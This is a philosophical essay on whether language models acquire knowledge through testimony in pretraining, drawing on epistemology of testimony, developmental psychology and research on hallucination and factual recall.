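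Burge has since given up other parts of the 1993 paper. Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, reports that Burge no longer thinks we can sometimes know by understanding alone, without relying on the senses, that someone has asserted something. Burge still holds that reason explains why believing people is reliable in normal conditions.

### Whether a corpus presents anything as true to a model

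Burge's first premise fits an older corpus well, since people wrote nearly all of it, but it is less secure now that models can produce intelligible text. The problem is with the hearer's part, which Graham splits into two steps. The hearer first takes an utterance to be someone's presenting P as true, then takes it at face value and believes P.

The Acceptance Principle does not require speakers to know who is listening. Someone who overhears a conversation on a train can learn from it, so it doesn't matter that encyclopedists write for people rather than for language models.

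It is unclear, though, whether a network in training takes their articles to be presented as true. The training program lowers the loss on an assertion, a question and a joke in the same way. Early in training the network understands nothing, so it cannot be accepting what it reads. Later it may well represent assertions differently from jokes, since the difference helps with prediction, and it might not need the concept of an assertion to do so. Graham raises the same question about children, who understand assertions but may not have that concept. But a child can understand an assertion and decline to believe it, whereas the weight update has no separate step for belief.

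*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) takes the stricter view that a text-trained model inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". A normal hearer trusts speakers under shared norms, and a normal speaker takes responsibility for what she asserts, but the model does neither. This seems a fair description of a model, but a two-year-old hardly trusts people under shared norms either, and anti-reductionists think she learns a great deal from them.

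### The argument from small children

Suppose that when Ines was two, her father told her that the animal in her picture book was a platypus. It seems that she then knew what it was. Graham (2018), in *Formulating reductionism about testimonial warrant and the challenge from childhood testimony*, says that reductionism requires three things that a child her age could not have: reasons for trusting her father, a justification for those reasons that did not itself come from testimony, and the ability to use those reasons. If she knew about the platypus anyway, testimony can give knowledge to a hearer who has not assessed the speaker.

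In *Testimony and the Infant/Child Objection*, Lackey (2005) argues that small children give us no grounds for preferring anti-reductionism to reductionism, because both theories face the same difficulty. She takes anti-reductionists to hold that a hearer's belief is justified if it is based on what a speaker said, the testimony is reliable, and the hearer has no undefeated defeater. The last condition is supposed to exclude careless hearers. If Ines was too young at two to recognise a reason for doubt, she met it only because she was incapable of failing it. If the condition instead requires an ability to recognise reasons for doubt, a child who cannot appreciate reasons for trusting people probably lacks that ability too.

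An anti-reductionist could reply that spotting a problem with a claim often takes less sophistication than assessing the speaker. A toddler who knows that the family cat is a cat may protest when an uncle calls it a dog, without thinking about the uncle's reliability. Lackey's symmetry seems weaker for doubts about a claim than for doubts about its source.

The reply works better for the child than for the model. A toddler resists a statement that clashes with what she has already learned, but training pushes a network harder toward such a statement.

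### What three- and four-year-olds can do

Psychologists have tested how early children start to assess speakers. In *Trust in Testimony*, Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004) introduced three- and four-year-olds to two informants, one who named objects correctly and one who named them wrongly. The children could then learn names for unfamiliar objects from the same two people. Children who correctly said which informant was reliable or unreliable on both of two tasks preferred the reliable one's new names. The other children showed no preference.

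A child guessing between two informants would pick the right one on both tasks one time in four, so the consistent group may have included a few lucky guessers, which would make the preference look weaker than it was. Pasquini and colleagues (2007) cite this experiment and two others as evidence that preschoolers use past accuracy as one cue when speakers disagree.

These results weaken the argument from children. They suggest that a three-year-old can do some of what Fricker asks, so the argument has to rely on younger children. But the results give little support to strict reductionism, because a child can tell that someone has misnamed a ball only if she already knows the word "ball", which she learned from other people.

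Some recent models have a similar ability. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites Khan and colleagues, who found that models consistently prefer some sources to others, and Zhou and colleagues, who found that models can adjust their trust to a source's record. Both studies looked at how models treat sources in text they are given after training, whereas the children used their skill while learning the new words.

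### Adults who screen what a child hears

In *Testimonial Knowledge in Early Childhood, Revisited* (2008), Sanford Goldberg accepts Lackey's point that a very young child cannot watch for defeaters, but argues that adults do it for her. Ines's parents chose her books and her babysitters. If her brother had told her that bleach was juice, her mother would have corrected the mistake. On this account, her parents' vigilance was part of the process that gave Ines her beliefs, so part of what made those beliefs good was outside her mind.

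Developers might play the same part for a model. They decide which text to train it on, and their software discards spam and other pages that look worthless. Ines's mother would have caught the mistake about bleach, but developers cannot check every claim in a corpus. A corpus may contain several trillion words, and someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need almost 23,000 years to get through one trillion. Developers therefore screen pages by general features, and their software will normally let through a well-written page that gives the wrong year for a treaty.

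Developers act more like Goldberg's adults in post-training. A rater who marks down a false answer is somewhat like a parent correcting a child who repeats nonsense from the playground. Raters correct only the mistakes they notice, so a model could be justified on subjects its developers checked carefully and not on others, while sounding equally confident about both.

Some anti-reductionists require the hearer herself to watch for defeaters. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions Goldberg and David Henderson's version, which requires her to be alert enough that she would respond if there were any. Whether a model in training meets this requirement can depend on the layout of a page. Suppose a page recommends a dose of some drug, and the publisher later adds a notice withdrawing the recommendation. The network predicts each token only from the tokens before it, so if the notice is at the top,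 the network can learn to use it when predicting the dose. If the notice is at the bottom, it doesn't affect how strongly training pushes the network to predict the dose, whereas a careful human reader would reach the notice and reconsider the recommendation.

### Functions and normal conditions

Burge's Acceptance Principle is about what "a person" may accept, but it may still apply to models because his underlying account of entitlement depends more on functions than on personhood. As Graham explains it, a belief has this entitlement if it comes from a capacity that has the function of forming true beliefs, is working normally on the occasion, and is reliable in normal conditions. Normal conditions are roughly those that explain how the capacity came to exist, so we judge a heart by how it works inside a body.

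So someone who unknowingly walks into a town of liars is still entitled to believe what they tell her, since she learned to understand people among mostly truthful speakers. Under the definition Lackey uses, she would not be justified, because their testimony is unreliable.

A model forms its capacities by training on its corpus, so the corpus would seem to supply the model's normal conditions. The model that learned from its corpus that Sydney is the capital of Australia could be entitled to that false belief if the rest of the corpus was sound, just as Ines would be entitled to hers if her parents had misread the calendar. But the model would not be entitled even to its true beliefs if most of the corpus was false.

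All this assumes that the model has a capacity whose function is to form true beliefs. Burge thinks such functions do not reduce to biological ones. Graham ties them to history in *Testimonial Entitlement and the Function of Comprehension* (2010). Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood is why hearts exist. Graham thinks our capacity to understand speech likewise has the function of giving us true beliefs, because doing so is part of why the capacity exists and has lasted.

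On a historical account of function, pretraining looks like the wrong kind of history to give a model the function of being accurate. The weights have their values because those values lowered the loss on next-token prediction. Keeping track of facts often helps with this, as it did for Othello-GPT, but where the facts and the text disagree, training rewards matching the text. Post-training is more promising, since raters reward accurate answers partly because they are accurate. Even then, the model could have this function without performing it reliably, as Graham's rabbit illustrates.

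### The charge of gullibility

Critics of anti-reductionism object that it permits people to believe almost anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives two examples. In Fricker's, you read a claim by an unknown blogger on an arbitrary website. In Lackey's, you see aliens drop a notebook written in what appears to be English, and you read in it that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. You have no particular reason to believe or disbelieve either report, yet believing it would seem foolish.

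The usual reply is that default trust gives way to defeaters, and adults have plenty of them. Anyone who knows how easy it is to publish nonsense online has some reason to doubt a random blogger. This reply works less well for the aliens, because we know nothing about them. They may be writing fiction, or using English-looking words to mean something else.

The reply also has a drawback, because an adult who knows enough about blogs to doubt them has most of the background knowledge that Fricker thinks she needs. In practice, then, the two theories have similar implications for experienced adults. They differ most over learners who know very little, such as a small child or a network early in training.

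*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) raises a similar worry about models. People can alter a training corpus however they like, and a model trained on suitably altered text would probably believe that "apples are rainbow-colored". The paper doesn't test this, but the loss formula makes it plausible if the alteration is consistent. A child who had never seen an apple would probably believe it too if her whole family told her so, though seeing one might change her mind.

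Real corpora are less uniform, and models may learn to trust some parts more than others. According to *How do LLMs give truthful answers?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a model that answers without reasoning step by step usually relies on what people wrote in relevant pretraining documents rather than weighing the evidence. It relies especially on documents like those that led to truthful answers in later training. That would be a kind of selective trust, similar to the children's preference for the informant who had named things correctly. But this selection affects which claims the model repeats, after pretraining has already taught it the claims of good and bad sources alike.

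## The view that what matters is the reliability of the whole chain

Reductionists and anti-reductionists both ask what a hearer needs before she may believe what she is told, and a network in training is an odd hearer on either theory. One can instead set aside the hearer's mind and look at how a claim was passed on. Someone discovered a fact, others wrote it down and copied it, developers trained a model on the copies, and the model now states it when asked. If that chain mostly produces true statements, perhaps the model's answers need no further justification.

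### Speakers who lack the knowledge they pass on

Many philosophers would object that the model itself has to know what it tells people. On the transmission view, a speaker can give someone knowledge by testimony only if she has it herself. Testimony, like memory, can then keep knowledge but not produce it. If models know nothing, the transmission view implies that nobody can gain knowledge from a model's testimony, however accurate the model is.

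Jennifer Lackey argues against this view in *Learning from Words* (2008). Her best-known case is Stella, a creationist who teaches evolution accurately. According to Zimmerman's (2008) review of the book, Stella regards the evidence against her belief as overwhelming but holds that belief on faith, and she is committed to keeping her religion out of the classroom. She therefore teaches what the evidence supports, even though she does not believe it.

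In Lackey's case of the consistent liar, brain damage has left a girl with two regular faults. When she sees a deer, she takes it for a horse, and when she thinks she has seen a horse, she lies and says it was a deer. Suppose that only 5% of her beliefs on some yes-or-no question are true, and that she says the opposite of what she believes 95% of the time. Her statements are then true in 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of cases, compared with 77% in the earlier example of mostly honest speakers whose beliefs were right 80% of the time.

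Lackey concludes that what matters is how reliable someone is as a speaker, whatever she is like as a believer. Philosophy Now's review of *Learning from Words* calls this the statement view of testimony. The statement must come from a reliable speaker who would not have made it if it had been false, and it must not be true by luck. Lackey also requires the hearer to have some positive reason to trust the speaker.

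The conditions on the speaker don't mention her beliefs, so a model could meet them and pass on knowledge whether or not it has beliefs. This is a practical advantage, because it is hard to find out what a model believes. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) argues that a model's reports of its own confidence are unreliable, and that it is unclear how to infer that confidence from its token probabilities.

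A defender of the transmission view can reply that Stella isn't really testifying but relaying the biologists' testimony, as a voicemail machine relays a caller's. This reply saves the principle, but it concedes most of what is needed to argue that people can learn from a model, since people plainly learn things from voicemail. Unlike a voicemail machine, which plays back what one caller said, a model draws on millions of writers and can produce a sentence that none of them wrote.

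Zimmerman accepts that the pupils learn from the creationist, but he doubts that a speaker's words matter more than her beliefs. Some pupils might come to share her view if they found out why she holds it, which suggests that they had been relying on assumptions about what she believes. He adds that liars and flatterers far outnumber people who selflessly teach what they don't believe, so hearers have good reason to care what a speaker thinks. That is sensible advice about people, because we have long experience of how their words relate to their beliefs. We have no such experience with models, and we currently learn more about a model's accuracy by checking its answers than from any theory of its beliefs.

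### Which process has to be reliable

Lackey's reliable speaker has a counterpart in reliabilism, Alvin Goldman's 1979 theory that justified beliefs come from reliable processes. The theory suits small children and perhaps models because it doesn't require either to give reasons. But a process's reliability is measured over a class of cases, and any particular belief belongs to many classes, which can have different rates of reliability. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman called this the generality problem in 1998.

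Zimmerman raises this objection against one of Lackey's examples. Fred trusts Helen, who is usually reliable, when she tells him that her friend Lucy is an expert on birds. Lucy isn't, and Lackey holds that Fred is not justified in believing what Lucy tells him about albatrosses. Zimmerman asks why the process that forms Fred's belief should be "trust what Lucy says about birds", which is unreliable, when it could equally be "trust the people Helen recommends", which is reliable.

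The choice is at least as wide for a model. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about drug doses, and gets 90% of the 900 questions on common drugs right but only 30% of the 100 on rare drugs. The process behind its answer about a rare drug is right 84% of the time if that process is "answering questions about doses", but 30% of the time if it is "answering questions about the doses of rare drugs".

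Describing the process as "pretraining" is too broad, because everything the model learned in that stage would then be justified or unjustified together. "Answering this question on this occasion" covers only one case, so the process would be either perfectly reliable or completely unreliable, and every true answer would count as justified. A reliabilist needs a principled description between these two, preferably one chosen before seeing which answers were right.

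### Corrections that survive training

In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, a preprint dated 14 August 2026, Brett Reynolds proposes describing the process by the ways in which facts can correct it. His unit of analysis is the whole arrangement that produces an answer, including the model and any documents, tools, sensors or human reviewers in use at the time. He calls an answer "answerable" to the facts to the extent that a mismatch between the two can affect what the arrangement produces, accepts or withdraws.

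The sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" could come from a laboratory instrument or from a text-only model. It would mean the same thing in both cases, and it could be true in both. If laboratory staff regularly check the instrument against known standards, they are likely to discover a wrong figure. If the model writes the sentence because laboratory reports tend to contain such figures, nothing connects the figure with the sample.

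Reynolds distinguishes three ways in which a model's output can depend on the world:

- **Causal ancestry** requires only that text in the corpus helped to shape the output.
- **Derivative answerability** requires that people had corrected the text against the facts, and that the effects of their corrections survived the selection of the corpus and the training.
- **Live answerability** requires a current route by which a newly found error can change the output.

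Suppose a chemist measures a compound's melting point and finds that a handbook has it wrong. The publisher corrects the figure, and a model trained on later editions gives the right one. The chemist's measurement constrains the model's answer through the handbook, so the answer is derivatively answerable to it. If another chemist finds a different error tomorrow, a model with fixed weights will go on giving the uncorrected figure. It becomes answerable to the new measurement only if it has some way to get the correction, such as searching the latest edition.

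Reynolds uses propaganda to show why causal ancestry isn't enough. A ministry's bulletins can leave traces in a corpus that last as long as those of a scientific literature, and the ministry may revise its bulletins as often as a laboratory revises its tables. But its editors are responding to the audience or the party line, so a model trained on the bulletins inherits many corrections that had nothing to do with facts such as the size of a harvest.

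In post-training, human ratings push a model toward the facts only where the raters checked the answer. Rewards from a program that checks answers are better in this respect, but they don't give the finished model live answerability, since a model that learned arithmetic with a checker can't consult one when it answers unless somebody supplies it.

If a user points out a mistake and the model revises its answer, the improvement usually ends with the conversation, because the weights have not changed. Reynolds also sets a higher standard, corrective control, which has five conditions. The relevant facts must reach the arrangement, it must be able to register a mismatch, its check must not simply repeat the original error, the mismatch must be specific enough to act on, and the arrangement must be able to improve the output in time. An alarm that correctly reports a faulty thermometer fails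 the last condition if everyone ignores it.

Derivative answerability is the part of this account that bears most directly on what a model has learned from text, and its survival condition is hard to meet. Even after the scientists have corrected the melting point, training will favour the old value if most pages still give it, just as it favoured "Sydney" when most documents gave that answer.

Reynolds's account gives a reliabilist a reason to divide "answering medical questions" into narrower categories. A model that can search clinical guidelines has access to the facts about standard treatments but not to a particular patient's blood pressure this morning, so a good record on questions about the guidelines is weak evidence that its answers about the patient are right.

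On this view, Reynolds also expects training on text to preserve the general patterns of a practice better than its particulars, such as exact quotations, identifiers and the names of sources. Some particulars will survive, but training gives the model no general way to track which record a detail came from. He expects inherited structure to be strongest where the text fully determines the facts, as the lists of moves did for Othello-GPT.

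Reynolds has proposed tests of his account but not run them. In one, a model would answer some medical questions that guidelines can settle and others that need a new measurement of the patient. Searching documents should help mainly with the guideline questions, and a measuring tool mainly with the others. If search alone helped equally with both, that would count against his account. He concedes that a simpler theory, on which models do better when they have the relevant information, also predicts the result he expects. The distinction between derivative and live answerability is clear enough to use without such tests, but it remains open whether the full account predicts anything the simpler theory does not.

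### Facts that appear only once

A chain can produce errors even if its sources made none. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves this for base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained, and for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern that would let anyone work them out. Birthdays are the standard example, since knowing a million people's birthdays does not help anyone work out another person's.

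Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, all true. Of these, 80 million are about a million famous people, with 80 statements each. The other 20 million are about people whose birthday is stated only once, perhaps in an obituary. The singleton rate is the number of people whose birthday is stated only once divided by the total number of statements, so it is 20/100 = 0.20. These people make up a much larger share of the people in the corpus, 20 million of 21 million, or 95%.

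The singleton rate matters because, by an estimate due to Alan Turing, it approximates the chance that the next observation will be of something new. If you catch 100 butterflies and 20 are the only one of their species in your net, the chance that the next belongs to a species you haven't caught is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday statements in a corpus are about people mentioned only once, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would be about people the corpus never mentioned. A base model that has learned to complete such statements with dates will supply dates for these people too, and nearly all of them will be wrong. The model may have memorised the birthdays of the people mentioned once, so its errors need not fall on them.

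The theorem of Kalai and colleagues is that, with probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question (364 for a birthday), and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the text. It compares the total probability the model gives to all the answers it rates above 1/E with how often those answers occur in the data. For the imagined corpus, the bound is

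0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ ≈ 0.18 − δ

The model must therefore get at least about 18% of birthdays wrong if δ is close to zero. With only 10,000 statements, the third term would be about 0.90 and the bound would not constrain the error rate.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large mismatch could usually lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities. But a model with a mismatch can avoid the errors. Suppose it gives the right date for everyone in the corpus and answers "I don't know" about everyone else, although the source always states a date. Then δ is about 0.20, and the bound falls below zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore deny that such errors are inevitable once post-training begins.

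The theorem makes strong assumptions: the data contain no errors, each fact can be written in only one way, the correct answers are random and independent of one another, and questions arrive in the same proportions as in training. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors if the data contain falsehoods or a fact can be stated in several ways. The result doesn't apply to facts that many documents repeat, such as the capital of Australia. An earlier version of the work, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), found no statistical reason why models must invent the titles of references. If models lose the names of well-known sources, as Reynolds predicts, the theorem will not explain it.

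An invented birthday is an awkward case for the comparison with testimony, because the model states the date as if reporting it, though nobody ever gave that date. Stella would be doing something similar if a pupil asked about a fossil missing from her textbook and she made up an age for it in the same confident voice. Her pupils might still learn from the lessons she took from the book, but only if she rarely did this or they could tell when she had.

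Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but developers have an incentive to let it guess. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) points out that most tests give no credit for "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

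Kalai and colleagues then told four models how they would be marked. Correct answers earned one point, abstentions earned nothing, and errors lost three points in one version of the test. All four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) scored below zero in that version. A model scores zero under this rule if three-quarters of its attempted answers are right, so all four attempted too many questions despite the warning.

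### Closed-book scores in 2026

Newer models do better. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, runs AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test in which models answer from their weights alone. Accuracy is the percentage of correct answers. The index, which runs from −100 to 100, adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores abstentions. In spring 2026, the company listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, with 57% accuracy and an index of 20, which implies that it answered about 37% of the questions wrongly. By about the start of October, the company's results page listed Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate, with 68% and an index of 46. This implies that it answered about 22% wrongly and left roughly 10% without a full answer.

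These averages combine common and rare facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separate them in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* and also ask where in the chain a fact is lost. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model can usually supply it when given the passage that leads up to it, and as recalled if the model can also usually answer four questions about it. Two of these questions run in reverse, from the answer back to the subject.

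The table shows results for Google's Gemini-3-Pro. "Popular" facts come from the most viewed fifth of the pages and "rare" facts from the least viewed fifth. "Thinking" means the model works through intermediate steps before answering. The last two rows are products of the percentages above them.

| | Popular facts | Rare facts |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled without thinking, if encoded | 84.6% | 63.3% |
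| Recalled with thinking, if encoded | 95.9% | 83.4% |
| Encoded and recalled without thinking | 84% | 60% |
| Encoded and recalled with thinking | 95% | 79% |

Models do worse on rare facts than on popular ones mostly because they fail to recall facts they have stored. This is nearly the reverse of the consistent liar, who had false beliefs but made true statements. For Lackey, a stored fact would not help a user if the model's statements were unreliable.

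The test also sets models an easier task than Kalai's theorem does. Wikipedia is a prominent source, and developers are likely to include even its rarely viewed pages in training, so these "rare" facts are much less obscure than a birthday in a single obituary. Each fact in the test also has one clear answer. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) applies a stricter standard to little-known facts with several verified accounts, counting recall as complete only if the model gives all of them and nothing false.

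These results suggest a partial answer to the generality problem. We should judge a model's answer by the model's record on facts that are about as widely repeated, under similar conditions, such as with or without thinking. The subject also matters, since Artificial Analysis found that models from three different laboratories led across its six subject areas. But a reader often can't tell which class an answer belongs to. According to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), models that fail on rare topics frequently write fluent false statements instead of expressing doubt, so a wrong answer about an obscure treaty may sound just like a right one about a famous war.

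## The view that pretraining is not the acceptance of testimony at all

A thermometer with a good record is worth consulting, even though it does not accept reports about the temperature. A language model may be similar. The process by which people's discoveries end up in its answers could be reliable even if the model never took anyone's word for anything. In that case, it makes no sense to ask whether the model was justified in taking their word.

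Philosophers who hold this view cite several differences between a network in training and a person listening. Nobody is talking to the network. It can't trust a writer or hold one to account, and every piece of text changes its weights, whereas a person can understand a sentence and reject it. It may also learn only that people say certain things, not that those things are true. Some of these differences matter much more to one theory of testimony than to another.

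### Words meant for someone else

The missing audience matters most on the assurance view, which treats testimony as a speaker's guarantee to a hearer. Richard Moran, who defended the view in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), contrasts a speaker's word with ordinary evidence. If Ines sees her mother's wet umbrella in the hall, she can infer that it is raining, whatever her mother intended. If her mother tells her that it is raining, her mother takes responsibility for its truth, which on Moran's account gives Ines a different kind of reason to believe it. Edward Hinchman describes telling as an invitation to trust. Benjamin McMyler stresses that the hearer can later pass challenges back to the speaker. If someone challenges Ines about the rain, she can refer them to her mother, who owes them an answer.

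An encyclopedist may offer her readers a guarantee that her article is accurate, but a network in pretraining can't accept that guarantee or go back to her if the article is wrong. If the assurance view of testimony is correct, the network receives no testimony.

The usual objection to the view is that people can learn from words that were not meant for them. Suppose Ines's brother overhears their mother from the next room. He hears the same words from the same reliable speaker, so his belief seems no worse than Ines's. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, cites Lackey's example of Sylvia Plath's diaries, which were published after her death. Plath did not write them for the public, yet readers learn about her life from them. Historians routinely learn from writing that was not meant for them, and they often learn things the writer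 never meant to report. They may infer from a steward's complaint about the price of bread that a harvest failed.

An assurance theorist can accept all this and say that the brother has good evidence but not his mother's word. This reply protects the theory, but it puts the model in the brother's position at best. Evidence is only as good as one's grounds for connecting it with the facts, and the brother has such grounds because he has known his mother all his life. A text-only model would need the sort of grounds that reductionists ask for, and it has very few of them.

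Other theories of testimony are much easier to apply to pretraining. Neither Burge's Acceptance Principle nor reliabilism requires the hearer to be the intended audience. Even Coady's definition, which requires a statement directed to people who need evidence, fits an encyclopedia article that a model learns from, because the article's human readers need the evidence.

### Who answers for a claim

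Sparrow and Flenady argue in *The Testimony Gap* (2025) that a machine cannot testify because it cannot take responsibility for what it says. They rely on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that to assert something is to act. A speaker who says that a pipe is copper commits herself to its conducting electricity and to its not being aluminium, and must defend the claim if someone disputes it. Sparrow and Flenady add that machines cannot be morally responsible for anything, which most writers on the ethics of AI accept. They conclude that machines cannot make assertions, and that a machine's output gives us no reason to believe anything unless a person vouches for it.

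Brandom's example is a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red" when it sees something red. You can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, just as you could from a light sensor. But the parrot hasn't described anything as red, because it has no idea that red things are coloured or that they can't also be green. A chatbot will say both of those things if asked. Sparrow and Flenady grant this, and reply that ChatGPT cannot stop at a red light or answer for failing to stop. The part about stopping is weak because software that drives a car does stop at red lights, so their argument has to rest on responsibility.

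Their conclusion is also weaker than it sounds. The parrot's squawk is good evidence of something red, and they allow that a person who has watched a machine perform well may form beliefs from its output. But they hold that person responsible if the belief turns out to be false, and they count "the machine said so" as only an excuse.

This argument is about models as speakers, but in pretraining the speakers are mostly people, who can answer for what they wrote. To apply it to pretraining, one would have to show that a hearer must be responsible too. Another of Brandom's examples suggests he might think so. A two-year-old walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire. Brandom doubts she understands what she has said, since she isn't about to grab her favourite toy and run. By that standard, Ines at two may not have understood much about the platypus in her picture book. Anyone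 who thinks Ines learned something from her father that day needs a less demanding standard for hearers, and a model would not automatically fail that standard because it lacks responsibility.

Freiman thinks the trouble lies in the theory of testimony, which philosophers built around people. He finds three assumptions in it: a testifier must intend to testify, must be open to praise or blame for what she says, and must be someone a hearer can trust. Trust here means more than reliance, because someone you trust can betray you, which a bridge you rely on cannot do. A machine's statements are then at most an imitation of testimony. Elizabeth Fricker calls recorded station announcements "fake testimony", although she accepts that passengers can learn the train times from them. Even Lackey, whose conditions on a reliable speaker do not include belief, holds that testimony comes from persons.

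Freiman proposes a separate category, AI-testimony, for true statements that an AI system generates without direct human involvement and that strike the hearer much as a person's would. The last condition makes the category depend partly on the interface. A chatbot that types out its answers slowly comes closer to meeting that condition, although the slow typing doesn't affect whether the answers are true.

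The three assumptions Freiman identifies all concern the speaker, and most of the people who wrote the corpus satisfy them. In his definition of AI-testimony, the hearer is still human. So his revision helps us understand what a user learns from a chatbot, but not whether the network could have learned from testimony.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, prefers to keep the old concepts unchanged and reason about an AI system as if it were a human testifier, while keeping track of where the likeness fails. One could likewise treat a network in training as if it were a hearer. The likeness seems good enough for working out how much evidence three copied reports provide, since that calculation doesn't involve trust or blame. It is no use for deciding whether anyone has wronged the network by lying to it.

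### Taking in a sentence without believing it

When Ines reads that Sydney is the capital of Australia, she can understand the sentence and reject it. Training adjusts a network's weights whatever the content of the text. This is a problem for theories that require the hearer to monitor speakers or watch for defeaters.

But a change in the weights isn't the same as a new belief. Take the corpus in which 90 documents give Canberra as the capital and 10 give Sydney, and suppose the model has already reached the best probability for Canberra, 0.9. Each Canberra document now pushes the score for "Canberra" up with a strength of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and each Sydney document pushes it down with a strength of 0.9. Over the whole set, the pushes come to

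90 × 0.1 − 10 × 0.9 = 0

Each document still changes the weights slightly, but the model's overall answer stays the same. Ines also changes when she rejects the sentence about Sydney, since she may remember for years that some website got it wrong. If the Sydney documents have a recognisable style, a network can do something similar by predicting "Sydney" only in pages of that kind.

It therefore makes more sense to look for acceptance in a model's answers than in individual weight changes. The model still differs from Ines, who rejected the sentence because she had a reason to think it false. The model may have kept "Canberra" simply because that answer appeared on more pages. This difference still counts against the theories that require monitoring, but a reliabilist can disregard it if the answers are mostly right.

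The computer scientist Murray Shanahan doubts for a different reason that pretraining produces beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he finds it misleading to speak of the beliefs of a bare model, which does nothing until developers build it into a larger system. We ordinarily use the word "belief" for creatures that find things out and change what they do accordingly. If you ask someone whether a pot is full of water, they can go and look, but a simple chatbot cannot. Shanahan does not rule out beliefs in such systems, and he thinks the word needs fewer caveats as developers add images, web searches, the ability to run code and eventually a robot's body.

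A network in pretraining is at the bottom of his scale, so he would presumably hesitate to say that it accepts anything. But learning words and accepting the claims they express can happen at different times. A child may learn to recite a prayer in Latin and only understand and believe it years later. Similarly, pretraining might store what people wrote, while any acceptance would belong to the more active system that developers later build from the same weights.

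### Models as libraries

If the network doesn't accept what people wrote, it might instead store their words for others to use. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that we should think of large models mainly as a way for people to use information that others have accumulated, and that the usual debate about intelligent agents is misconceived. Cosma Shalizi, a co-author, defines a cultural technology on his website as one that changes how ideas pass from mind to mind, as writing and printing did (CRS 2025). *AI as Social Technology*, an essay that builds on the article, compares models to libraries, languages, markets and bureaucracies.

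On this view, asking whether a model was entitled to accept its corpus is like asking whether a library was entitled to accept its books. The testimony passes from the writers to the model's users. Whether the users should believe it depends on how trustworthy the writers are and how well the technology passes on what they wrote.

Unlike a library, however, a model often produces sentences that nobody wrote. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, try to explain how such sentences can mean anything if the model has no beliefs or intentions. They begin with a page from a biography of Shakespeare that blows into a faulty photocopier and is copied by accident. The word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet because a chain of causes connects it to what the biographer wrote. They call this derivative reference.

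Lederman and Mahowald extend the idea to new sentences by imagining a program that takes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and swaps in another name from its data. It might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but makes sense. The name gets its meaning from earlier uses, and the sentence gets its structure from the original. Grammar alone doesn't make a sentence meaningful, as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" shows. They therefore suggest that a model's new sentences have derivative meaning if the model produces intelligible text because people gave it intelligible text. As a rough test, a model trained on gibberish should produce gibberish, and they think it very plausible that one would.

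The same test applies to truth. A model trained on a mostly false corpus would probably produce mostly false statements, so truth in the corpus makes a difference. But a model can learn from a corpus without a single error and still invent birthdays for people it has never come across. Training preserves intelligibility better than truth. The sentence that Obama was born in 1564 takes its meaning from what people wrote, but their testimony doesn't support it, since nobody ever said it. So a model's statements don't have the standing of the testimony it learned from just because their meaning derives from that testimony.

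Lederman and Mahowald are not fully convinced by the library view themselves. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person, and state true facts using the name. It described "Marion Starlight", who sat on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. This is evidently Robespierre, but presumably no one had ever called him Marion Starlight, so the name can't have inherited its reference from the corpus. The simplest explanation is that the model intends the name to refer to Robespierre.

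According to interpretationism, a theory associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs and intentions if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that, for anyone who gives interpretationism some credence, the Marion Starlight example is some evidence that models have beliefs and intentions. A defender of the library view could answer that the reader supplies the reference. Lederman and Mahowald think this is the most promising reply, but it has trouble explaining why a sentence that the wind wrote in the sand by chance means nothing, since a reader would understand it just as well. If they are right about the example, a model may have beliefs after all, and it is again reasonable to ask what justifies them.

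### What the words are about

A more basic worry is that a text-only model's word "Canberra" might not refer to the city, because the model has never had any contact with it. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, answer that the strings in a corpus have histories. No one alive has met Shakespeare, but we can refer to him because we belong to a community whose use of his name goes back to him. A model's use of the name has a history that leads back to him too. Lederman and Mahowald think the argument depends on whether models belong to our speech community. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* disagrees with Mandelkern and Linzen, arguing that words get their meaning from a speaker's intentions.

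If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, the model with the swapped corpus, in which most documents name Sydney as the capital, produces a false statement about a real city. That would answer the objection that models only manipulate symbols, but it wouldn't show that either model has learned which city is the capital rather than which city people say is the capital.

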